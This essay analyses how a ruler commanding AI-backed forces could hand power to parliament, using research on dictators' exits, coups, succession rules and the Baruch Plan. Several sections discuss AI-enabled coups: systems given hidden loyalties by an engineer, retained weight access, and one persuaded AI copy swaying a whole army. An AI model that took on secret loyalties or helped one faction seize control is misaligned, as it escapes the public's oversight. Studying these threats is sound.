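A constitution of this kind promises the old elite immunity and also gives them continuing power to defend that promise. Albertus and Menaldo find that inherited constitutions go together with proportional representation, right-wing heads of government, influential armies, and elite control of local politics. Proportional representation helps small conservative parties win seats in the legislature, where they can block laws hostile to the old elite. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave the outgoing National Party a place in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement.

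Albertus and Menaldo suggest that a democracy may keep rules its former rulers designed for their own benefit because opponents find it too difficult to assemble a coalition large enough to change them. An attack on the constitution also gives the army and the old elite a clear signal to resist together. A government that ignores an immunity clause makes people wonder which other laws it will ignore. Meanwhile, the old elite can use its protected position to finance parties and redraw electoral districts.

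This protection undermines part of what a willing ruler wanted to achieve. If the general reserves seats for his friends and gives his officers a veto, he will be safer, but power will be less widely shared. He could ask for much narrower terms, such as immunity for himself and a pension. Those terms would leave parliament free to govern, but he would have fewer allies who could stop it from cancelling them.

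### Elections and a life after office

Holding elections may improve a dictator's chances of leaving office safely even before the country is democratic. *Retirement Planning for Dictators* (Tanaka 2016) found that 63.5% of autocrats who held competitive elections left office safely, compared with 39.7% of those who did not. Competitive elections here are those with a legal opposition, more than one legal party and a choice of candidates, whether or not the count was honest. After Tanaka reweighted the second group to resemble the first in characteristics such as age, type of regime, national income and human rights record, autocrats who held elections were still about 34% more likely to leave safely.

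Tanaka thinks holding an election helps protect a ruler after he leaves power. He gains a reputation for respecting the rules, and foreign governments hesitate to punish him because they want other autocrats to follow his example. He may also trade the election for an explicit guarantee. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana secured a new constitution that protected members of his regime from prosecution at home, and Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's last communist leader, obtained the new post of president.

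The result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Tanaka uses how a ruler left office as a proxy for what happened to him afterwards. An autocrat who steps down after losing an election has left by the rules, so he counts as safe almost by definition. Tanaka reports that manner of exit and later fate nearly always match in his data, but he counts a natural death in office as a regular exit. The reweighting also cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as a private assurance from the army.

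Tanaka, Debs, and Albertus and Menaldo all used Archigos, the dataset of leaders that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled, so their findings support one another less than findings from three separate datasets would. Archigos covers a leader's fate only for the first year after he leaves office.

A ruler may also fear having nothing to do. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, Baturo examined the later lives of 1,171 leaders between 1960 and 2010. Almost one in three retired completely, and many others stayed in politics or turned to business, charities or diplomacy. Baturo argues that leaders find it easier to leave when they have seen earlier leaders leave and prosper. The first person to give up AI-backed power would have no such example. Money can help a little. Tanaka mentions a foundation that offers African leaders who were elected and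 left peacefully five million dollars over ten years and $200,000 a year for life. That is a small sum for someone who controls a country's economy.

### Four exits

Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia on 31 December 1999. Vladimir Putin, whom he had made prime minister, became acting president and signed a decree that same day giving Yeltsin immunity from prosecution. The immunity held until Yeltsin died in 2007. Yeltsin was ill and had kept no office, so Putin had little to fear from him and little to gain by revoking it.

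Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to protect himself by keeping some power. When he resigned in March 2019, he remained chairman of the Security Council, a post the law let him hold for life. During violent unrest in January 2022, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, took the chairmanship from him. A court later sent one of Nazarbayev's nephews to prison, and in 2023 Kazakhstan repealed the law that set out his privileges.

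José Eduardo dos Santos stepped down in 2017 after 38 years as president of Angola, but remained head of the ruling party for another year. When he left the presidency, his daughter ran the state oil company and a son ran the sovereign wealth fund. The new president, João Lourenço, dismissed both within months, and a court sentenced the son to prison in 2020. Dos Santos moved to Barcelona, where he died in 2022. Even if he had felt safe leaving office, his children had good reason to want him to stay. A ruler's relatives and aides may obstruct a handover for the same reason.

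Augusto Pinochet had the most elaborate protection. According to Albertus and Menaldo, his constitution gave Chile senators for life, an electoral system that favoured his allies, and an army that chose its own commander. He handed over the presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until March 1998. That October, British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. He returned home in 2000, and Chilean courts then removed the immunity that Tanaka notes his senate seat was supposed to give him. He died in 2006 without a conviction.

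Pinochet is counted as unpunished in Albertus and Menaldo's data because nothing happened to him in his first year out of power. By that measure, Dos Santos and Nazarbayev would also count as unpunished. The cases of Kazakhstan and Angola suggest that a successor may see a retired ruler's remaining power as a threat and take it away, which fits Debs's argument. Chile is counterevidence, since Pinochet was safest while he still commanded the army, and the first serious action against him came from a foreign judge who was not party to the bargain.

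### What AI-backed power would change

In Debs's model, a former ruler is in danger because he could still use violence. A retired general's hold on an ordinary army fades as his officers retire and his successors promote their own people. AI-backed power might not fade, because a copy of the model weights or a secret loyalty in the systems the ruler handed over could still work twenty years later. Parliament would struggle to prove that he had kept neither.

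Suspicion alone might then be enough to get him killed. In the earlier example, each faction gained about 17 cents by killing a former ruler of strength 3, at a cost of 10 cents. If they are unsure whether he has that strength or none, they will kill him when they think it more than 60% likely that he has it. If hidden access would instead let him take the whole dollar, each faction stands to lose 33 cents, and a suspicion of just over 30% is enough. The more powerful the systems are, the less evidence frightened people need before they act against a former ruler, even though he may have kept no access.

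Democracy might also protect the ruler less than it protected the dictators in Debs's figures. Elections made those dictators less threatening because soldiers alone could not easily overturn a popular government. If one person with hidden access to the AI system could do so, his successors would have reason to fear him however well the elections worked. Killing him might not even remove the danger, because an aide could know the passwords, or the system could act without him. A careful government might therefore keep him alive but under guard, instead of letting him retire as promised.

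The constitutional safeguards would also weaken. Chile's officers could defend Pinochet's constitution by refusing orders, but automated forces would have no such officers. A council able to bind both the ruler and parliament might replace them, but it would need some actual control over the AI systems.

The ruler could try to protect himself with AI instead. A small set of machines that obey only him could guard his house, watch for plots and test his food, and no successor could bribe them. Human bodyguards are often enough for a former president because the state's soldiers may hesitate to attack him. Automated forces might attack as ordered, so his machines would have to be powerful enough to hold them off, and perhaps powerful enough to threaten the government. That would bring back the security dilemma. Parliament might strengthen its forces around his house or move to disarm him, which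 would give him reason to want more guards.

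## Rivals and successors at home

Even if parliament finds a way to keep the general safe in retirement, he still has to ask who will end up commanding the automated forces. A rival, such as his staff officer, might capture them while command is changing hands. Or a successor might take office lawfully, perhaps decades later, and then use the forces to rule alone. Good planning could shorten the first danger to weeks or days, but the second lasts as long as the forces do.

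### What usually follows an autocrat

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), traced the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its basic rules, often informal, about which group leaders come from and whose interests count. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. After extremists assassinated President Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and clerics replaced the monarchy with an autocracy of their own. After protests drove out Tunisia's dictator in 2011, the soldiers and civilians who had supported him helped the country towards democracy.

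Tunisia's outcome, democracy, is the least common of the three. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of these led to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democracy. For a willing ruler, both of the other outcomes are failures. If a deputy inherits the automated forces and governs as the general did, power is no more widely shared than before.

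Most of these leaders were not trying to share power, so the figure is too pessimistic for one who is. Fewer than one in five regimes brought down by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or through rule changes made by insiders. A chance that high would satisfy a ruler who needs 60% or 70%, as in two of the earlier examples.

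That number makes peaceful handovers look more successful than they are, though. Under the coding rules, an election ends a regime only if an opponent of the ruling group wins and takes office, so a handover that fails because the army annuls the result is not counted. Countries that manage a peaceful change may also have stronger parties and courts to begin with, and Geddes and colleagues did not control for such differences. Their figure also shows only whether democracy followed, not how long it lasted.

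The odds are worse for personalist dictators, whom a ruler with AI-backed power would probably resemble. More than 80% of their regimes ended by force. About half of the personalist regimes that ended after the Cold War led to democracy, compared with about two-thirds of dominant-party regimes.

Some seizures of power happen just after a lawful succession. When President Barrientos of Bolivia died in 1969, a civilian took over under the constitution, and the army commander soon overthrew him. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled for 26 years with a party, a legislature and regular elections, but when he died in 1984 the army took power within about a week. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng contrasts Guinea with Tanzania, which started out with similar institutions and has had four peaceful changes of leader since independence.

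A ruler's most likely rival is a colleague. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik showing that most departures of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 were unconstitutional, and that members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those.

Such colleagues need not be power-hungry. Kokkonen and Sundell also cite Montesquieu, who argued that when the succession is unclear, possible contenders expect prison or death if someone else wins, which gives them more reason to seek power themselves. Suppose the general has two deputies who would both be content to serve under parliament. Each knows he will be the first arrested if the other captures the forces. If one moves loyal technicians into the command centre as a precaution, the other will see a plot, and the security dilemma can produce a coup that neither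 wanted.

### How few people a seizure might need

Ordinary plotters need help, and the people they ask can refuse or inform on them. Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, each of whom is 90% likely to join and keep quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is about 12%, compared with 81% for a plot that needs only two.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how AI could reduce the number of helpers a coup needs and identifies three risk factors. The most basic is that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. The others are that AI systems could have secret loyalties, and that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design and breaking into computers.

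Forethought mainly considers how someone might take over a state that still relies on people. A handover would start from a worse position, because the ruler's systems may already obey one person. Somebody has to make them obey parliament instead, and whoever does the technical work may be able to make them obey him. An engineer who gives the systems a hidden loyalty to himself might be able to take control months after parliament thought the handover was complete. If the general's deputies have better AI advisers than parliament does, they will understand the transfer better than the people supposed to supervise it.

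A period when authority is unclear would make all this worse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state but have no clear guidance about which comes first when they conflict. Forethought also asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. Suppose parliament is to take command at noon, and at eleven an officer announces that an emergency has suspended the transfer. Human commanders would probably hesitate, call one another and wait to see what others did. Thousands of copies of the same AI system might all reach the same answer at once, so an officer who persuaded one copy might persuade the whole army.

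Automation could also make the transfer safer. Machines have no careers to protect and would not mutiny over pay. There would be fewer officers to worry about, and the change of command might take minutes. Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies and governments. If the systems reliably refused any order outside the agreed procedure, the staff officer would have a harder task than his predecessors had with human troops. AI therefore reduces both the number of potential rivals and the number of helpers each would need, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

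All of this is speculative, since nobody has staged a coup of this kind and Forethought's scenarios are invented examples. The report assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields, and it described such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025. The dangers from loyal and secretly loyal systems also arise only if governments and armies use AI widely. The argument about helpers is the least speculative part, because conspiracies are known to fail when someone refuses to help or reveals the plan.

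### The trouble with naming an heir

The general could try to prevent a scramble by naming his successor well in advance. The political scientist John Herz pointed out in 1952 that this creates a danger, which he called the crown-prince problem. The heir gains from the ruler's early death or removal, and his position brings allies and resources that would help him arrange it. But if the ruler names nobody, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after he dies. They expect a struggle and prepare for it. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem.

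An heir also has to worry that the ruler will change his mind. Mao Zedong's first intended successor, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody in 1969. That year the Chinese Communist Party named Lin Biao as the next successor in its constitution, and in 1971 Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. *Last step to the throne* models such relationships mathematically, and in its model conflict is most likely in the middle. At first the heir is too weak to threaten the ruler. Near the end of his life, the ruler has little to gain from replacing the heir. In between, the heir is strong enough to frighten the ruler and still has a long time to wait. If a handover with a published timetable works similarly, the general and the incoming leadership should worry most about the middle of the transition.

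When a ruler names an heir, the other contenders also learn that they have lost. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that earlier research neglected these losing contenders. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe lost power in 2017 after he dismissed his vice-president and cleared the way for his wife, which left the vice-president's side with no peaceful way to gain the presidency. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem for decades. The outgoing president chose his successor from the cabinet but kept three or four ministers in contention for as long as possible. The losers then had no time to organise before the party united behind the winner. By Sharman's count, this produced 11 peaceful transfers between 1934 and 2000.

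In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed solving the crown-prince problem by having the eldest son inherit. Everyone then knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone lives to 75, half of all coups succeed, and failed plotters die. The ruler is 55 and his son is 30. If the son waits, he will rule for 25 years, from age 50 to 75. A coup now would give him an even chance of 45 years, or an average of 22.5, so he does better by waiting. Now suppose the heir is instead the ruler's 50-year-old brother. He would rule for only 5 years if he waited, but a coup would give him an even chance of 25 years, or an average of 12.5, so he has a reason to strike.

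### What happened to kings with heirs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, with two common alternatives. Under agnatic seniority, the crown passed to the ruler's eldest brother. In elective monarchies, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if people in his own country murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

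| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

On these figures, kings were in more danger with an obvious heir of about their own age than with no obvious heir. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that the crown-prince problem was worse for rulers than the coordination problem.

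Kings who were already secure may have been better able to impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods under different succession rules within each of the 12 states that had changed theirs. After controlling for factors such as parliaments, foreign threats and whether the previous king had been overthrown, they found that the risk of deposition at any given time was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation, but a country may still have adopted primogeniture just as it was becoming calmer. They also counted a new succession law only once it had produced at least one orderly succession and the new king had survived his first year, which excluded laws that failed immediately.

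Kokkonen and Sundell's later article, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), examines transfers of power in 28 states over 800 years. It uses only successions that followed a monarch's natural death, because the unrest that leads rebels to kill a king may also lead to civil war. Even these successions substantially increased the risk of civil war. Wars of succession became much rarer where hereditary monarchy replaced elective monarchy.

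Modern dictators can write an heir into the constitution. Frantz and Stein's *Countering Coups* (2017) finds that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts, because some ambitious colleagues then have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) argues that constitutional rules also help the old leader leave peacefully and the new one take over.

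Sharman doubts that the rules deserve the credit. In a working paper, he uses about 2,400 yearly records from 103 countries to estimate how likely a coup was in each case, and finds that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the danger of a coup was high. If rulers name heirs mainly when they already feel safe, the heir may have little to do with the calm that follows. In that case, the general might announce a recipient in the hope of becoming secure, although the rulers who did this successfully were already secure.

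A willing ruler would not want to found a dynasty. Rousseau complained that people had risked having children, monsters or imbeciles as kings to avoid disputes over choosing good ones. That trade-off looks much worse when the heir also inherits an automated army.

Tullock's reasoning about the son also applies to elections. Politicians who lose can run again in a few years, so they give up little by waiting and have little reason to risk everything on a coup. But this keeps the peace only while the losers believe that there will be another election, which they may doubt because the winner of the first one will command the automated forces.

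### Misuse by a lawful successor

The successor problem appears in the rules Geddes and colleagues use to decide when an autocracy begins. Under one rule, an autocracy begins when a government wins power democratically and then limits competition, for example by arresting opposition politicians. In such a case, no one seizes power during the transfer, which may go exactly as planned.

Nepal shows how a successor can take back power that a ruler has shared. In 1990 mass protests led King Birendra to accept a constitutional monarchy, and an elected government followed in 1991. The palace kept close ties to the army. Birendra was killed in a massacre at the palace in 2001, and his brother Gyanendra inherited the throne. Gyanendra dismissed the government in 2005 and ruled directly, but weeks of protests and a general strike forced him to restore parliament in 2006. Even if Birendra had proved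 that he would keep his promise to share power, that would not have bound his brother. People also could not count on a general strike to stop a ruler who had automated soldiers and workers.

Rules that restrain successive leaders may also last only until one leader is strong enough to ignore them. After Mao's death, the Chinese Communist Party built a system in which each generation of leaders chose and prepared the next. The system had become fairly orderly by the early 2000s, according to Marovic (2022), but Xi Jinping dropped the expected transition and took a third term as party leader in 2022.

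The general can reduce the risk of a later president seizing power far more by limiting what future presidents are able to do than by finding a trustworthy first one. Suppose he expects twenty presidents over the next century, and each is 5% likely to try to keep power for good. The chance that at least one tries is about 64%. Guaranteeing that the first never tries would lower it only to 62%. But if other institutions could stop nine attempts out of ten, the chance that any president succeeds would fall below 10%.

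These figures are based on the same level of risk for every president, which is probably optimistic because an office that controls an automated army will attract people who want that control.

### Two Roman abdications

After winning a civil war, Sulla became dictator of Rome late in 82 BC, with no time limit and the authority to rewrite the laws. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Then he rebuilt the constitution around the Senate, and by 79 BC at the latest he had given up the dictatorship and become a private citizen. He died of natural causes in 78 BC. He was a willing ruler only in a limited sense, since he wanted to share power among a few hundred senators and had already killed many of those who might have objected.

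The balance of power Sulla designed lasted only about a decade. He had stripped the tribunes, who were meant to protect ordinary citizens, of most of their power to propose laws, and had barred them from higher office so that ambitious men would avoid the post. He had also given senators sole control of juries. In the year of his death, the consul Lepidus began to campaign against Sulla's settlement, and he soon led an army against Rome and lost. In 75 a new law allowed former tribunes to hold higher office again. In 70 the consuls Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for Sulla, gave the tribunes back their powers, and another law ended the senators' monopoly of juries. Some of Sulla's work survived, including the larger Senate and the permanent criminal courts.

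Sulla also left in place the means he had used to take power. He made it treason for a governor to lead troops out of his province without permission. But soldiers still depended on their general for land when they retired, as Sulla's own men had when they followed him to Rome. Julius Caesar reportedly said that Sulla had not known his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship. In 49 BC Caesar led his army into Italy, and he later became dictator for life.

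The emperor Diocletian planned his succession more carefully. He had taken power in AD 284 after decades in which armies made and killed emperors. By 293 he had divided the work between two senior emperors, himself and Maximian, and two junior ones, Constantius and Galerius. The juniors would move up and new juniors would take their places, so there would always be an adult with experience of command ready to take over. On 1 May 305 Diocletian retired and made Maximian do the same, and Constantius and Galerius moved up as planned.

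The new junior emperors were Severus and Maximinus Daia. The choice passed over two grown men who might have expected a share of power, Constantius's son Constantine and Maximian's son Maxentius. When Constantius died at York in July 306, his troops proclaimed Constantine emperor. In October Maxentius took power in Rome, and his father came out of retirement to join him. Severus marched against them, lost, and died in captivity. In 308 Diocletian's former colleagues asked him to return. He refused, and according to one story he told them that they would not ask if they could see the cabbages he had grown. The wars continued on and off until 324, when Constantine became sole ruler.

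Diocletian may not have left entirely willingly. He had been seriously ill, and the Christian writer Lactantius, who hated him, claimed that Galerius forced him out. Either way, the transfer succeeded, but the arrangement failed at the next vacancy, 15 months later. Diocletian's plan depended partly on his colleagues' respect for him, which he could not pass on, and on soldiers who had never pledged to uphold any constitution.

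Automated forces would remove one cause of this failure, because they could be designed to obey the holder of an office rather than a dead commander's son. But an emperor with such forces could also get rid of his three colleagues more easily.

### A ruler who outlives the problem

The general may not have to solve any of this soon. Forethought suggests that people who took power with AI might keep it indefinitely. Advanced medicine might extend the general's life, or AI advisers might do his work when he is too old for it. He could also leave instructions for AI systems to follow after his death.

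The deaths of ordinary dictators give little reason to expect that shared rule will eventually arrive by itself. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) find that most changes of leader create opportunities for regime change, but that a death in office does not, because it tends to leave the dictator's system in place. If the general wants to share power, he will have to do it deliberately, and a longer reign only delays that step.

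A much longer life would also undermine Tullock's solution. In the earlier example, the son could expect 25 years in power if he waited, the difference between his age and his father's. If everyone lived to 150, he would still get those 25 years, but only after waiting 95. A successful coup would give him 120 years, so a coup with even odds would give him 60 on average. Before, he would have preferred to wait unless a coup had at least a 56% chance of success. Now he would attempt one if the chance were above 21%. Rivals who might have waited for an old ruler to die would have the same reason to act sooner.

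The ruler's machines might keep the heir's chance of success far below 21%, in which case the heir would wait. But the machines protect the ruler only while they clearly obey him, so that chance would rise on the day he tried to transfer control of them. By then, several people might have been waiting for that day for decades. After another eighty years in command, the ruler may also no longer be willing to give up power.

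The general could order the systems to defend the new constitution for ever and to obey no one who breaks it. Instructions that outlast him may have an advantage, because a dead ruler can't be overthrown, but they would not give the population shared rule. People would still live under his decisions, and nobody could persuade him to change them. Had Sulla left such systems, Pompey and Crassus could not have restored the tribunes' powers, and the many Romans who wanted those powers back would have had to live under one man's opinions of 81 BC.

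If the general allows amendments, whoever controls them becomes his successor, and he has to decide whether to trust that person or body. The same question arises if he allows none, because no instructions cover every case. Someone must decide whether a disputed election breaks the constitution, or whether a new kind of weapon counts as part of the armed forces. If people decide, they hold much of the power he meant to lock away. If the AI systems decide, he has given that power to them, and he will not be there to see how they interpret his wishes. The hardware will also wear out, and each replacement is another transfer of control, because someone has to install newer systems and show that they follow the same instructions.

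## Other states

The automated forces that the general wants to hand over also guard his country's borders. If he divides command among several institutions, or slows it down so that parliament can debate each order, a neighbouring state may attack during the confusion or overtake his country in AI. If he leaves command with one person so that the country can react at once, the neighbour has to fear that he or some later ruler will use the forces to attack it, and it may strike first. Either way, the safety of a handover depends partly on what other governments do.

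No court or police force stands above states to ease the security dilemma between them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks why they are not constantly at war without one. Much of his answer depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

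Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis treats the cost of weapons and the timing of their use as separate questions.

An arms race settles down if each side can offset the other's extra spending with a smaller amount of its own. Suppose the neighbour spends an extra 100 million on its forces, and the general can restore his country's safety by spending 50 million. His spending makes the neighbour slightly less safe, so it adds 25 million, he adds 12.5 million, and so on. The additions shrink towards zero, and the total approaches 200 million. But if each side has to spend 120 million to offset 100 million, the additions keep growing, from 100 million to 120 million to 144 million and so on.

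If a country does better by striking first than by waiting, even a government that wants peace may attack, because it expects the other side to reason the same way. This matters a great deal for a handover, which probably includes some period when the country's forces respond slowly or to the wrong people. A week of muddled orders may do little harm where defence is strong, but if a surprise attack can win the war, that week may be a neighbour's best chance to attack.

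Countries also differ in their margin for error. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch trouble on the Continent calmly from its island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to intervene early. A large country with forces to spare can take more risks with a handover than a small one whose capital is an hour from the border.

Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs may be wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attack had the advantage because Bismarck's wars had been short, with limited losses. So when war seemed likely, their armies rushed to move first. The fighting showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks Germany and France could each have been secure behind strong defences if they had understood the weapons they already had.

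Whether AI favors attack or defense is unknown, and the best evidence concerns software. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that people in industry and government regarded Anthropic's model Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. These cases show that AI can attack computer systems, but not that attackers have the advantage, because owners can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. A ministry that repairs its software within hours may gain from such AI, while a power station that updates once a year probably loses.

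There is less evidence about drones and other automated weapons, and the balance between attack and defense could change with each generation of AI systems. So a ruler is guessing if he says that he must keep sole command because attack has the advantage, or that his country can safely relax.

### Whether outsiders can tell the difference

If weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack, a peaceful country can arm itself without frightening anyone. Jervis considers forts the clearest example, because they can't advance into another country. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack. Many others fall in between. In 1973, for example, Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel.

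Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | States alarm one another somewhat, but most can be fairly safe |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

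He thinks most of history has resembled the top right of the table, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left.

AI-backed forces probably belong in the top row. A data centre is as immobile as a fort, but its software can reach networks in other countries, and the same AI system can plan a defence or an invasion. Outsiders who count data centres therefore learn little about what the software has been ordered to do. Secret ways of breaking into foreign computers also depend on surprise, because the victim can block them once it knows about them. A few preparations look defensive, such as radar, short-range interceptors and repairs to a country's own software, but even these could protect a government that plans to attack later. A country that has promised to defend distant allies will need forces that can travel, whether or not it plans to attack anyone.

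Shared command might reassure the neighbour. Jervis observes that fear holds international coalitions together better than the hope of gain, and that single dominant nations, such as Napoleon's France, have waged most of the major campaigns of expansion. By inference, the same may be true of a council inside one country. If so, a neighbour would have less to fear from forces that several office-holders must agree to use. But the need for agreement could also delay the response to an invasion. The general could let one officer repel an attack but require parliament's consent to start one. The neighbour would then need a way to verify that the machines follow this rule.

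### Whether one state could dominate the rest

How much the neighbour fears the general also depends on how much power AI could give him. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think such sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

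If that is right, a willing ruler has less reason to fear that a foreign state will race ahead while parliament learns to run the forces, because other states could stop it. But his own computers would be just as exposed, and the neighbour might mistake his concentrated command for a bid for dominance. He could bury the data centres or spread them over more sites. A government preparing to dominate its neighbours would do the same, so these precautions could provoke the attack he fears.

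Others doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate a nuclear-armed country, a state would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest say this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold, citing Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) and Mitre and colleagues (2025).

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missile launchers, some in forests and some at sea, and an AI-guided surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13%. On average two launchers survive, and their missiles could destroy two of the attacker's cities. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation.

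Submarines are probably the hardest part of a nuclear force to neutralise. Jervis noted in 1978 that a state which wanted to protect its cities from nuclear retaliation would have to find the other side's missile submarines, and that having more missiles of its own would not help it do so. AI might improve the search. A single breakthrough that revealed every submarine, or blocked every order to launch, would greatly change the example, because the launchers would then succeed or fail together. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether such a breakthrough is possible. Even if it is not, a ruler could still dominate neighbours that have neither nuclear weapons nor allies who would use them on their behalf.

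### Whether rivals would start a preventive war

Fear of domination can lead a state to start a war even if domination was never possible. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's model, a foreign government could tolerate a 10% risk of domination. Patell and Guest also identify three things that such a government may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leading state will get it, and that this state would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the foreign government puts the chance of each at one half, given the ones before it. The risk of domination is then 12.5%, and the government attacks. If it lowered its estimate of the last chance to one in three, the risk would fall to about 8%, and it would not attack. A modest amount of reassurance may therefore be enough to prevent a war. Governments that expect to catch up later can tolerate more risk.

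In this example, the general starts from a worse position if he already has systems that could give him such an advantage. The neighbour can no longer hope that he will fail to get them, so the risk is a 50% chance that the systems give him the advantage times a 50% chance of misuse, or 25%. To bring it down to 10%, the general would have to persuade the neighbour that the chance of misuse was only 20%. A handover could make this harder, because the neighbour may have watched the general leave its territory alone for twenty years but know nothing about how parliament will behave.

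Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and colleagues (2025) among those who think it least likely.

The closest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war, and a listener recalled him arguing for a nuclear attack before it was too late.

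The United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe report that it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and knew too little about the Soviet atomic sites to choose targets. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe. The American public was tired of fighting, and many officials were confident that their lead would last. The Soviet Union, which had the most to fear from the American monopoly, did not attack either, but built its own bomb.

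This record gives some support to the view that preventive war is unlikely, but it is a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe believe a strike could have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed and had known where the Soviet sites were. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an attacker who believed a cyberattack would disable them without starting a wider war would have less reason to hold back than Truman had.

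### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic weapons, the United States offered to pass control of them to an international body. This is the nearest precedent for handing AI-backed power to such a body. The physicist Niels Bohr had already urged President Roosevelt in 1944, before the first bomb exploded, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it.

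In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who headed the US government's wartime research office, proposed establishing international control of atomic energy in stages. Countries would first share basic science through a United Nations agency, then accept inspectors and gradually exchange information about their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the question.

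A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked out the most detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They did not believe inspectors alone could stop a government from cheating. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while countries kept their own power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if it collapsed, no country would be left with all of them. The United States would transfer its bombs and factories to the authority in phases.

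President Truman then made Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, the American representative on the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan and changed it. He wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke the rules, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. In *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian minister Evatt passed on Baruch's statement that the United States would stop making bombs once control had been "put into effective operation".

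Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | An international authority starts work, and countries share information in stages | The authority surveys Soviet resources | All countries ban atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | In the last phase | After control is fully effective | Within three months |
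| Protection against cheating | The authority owns the dangerous plants and spreads them among countries | Swift punishment with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

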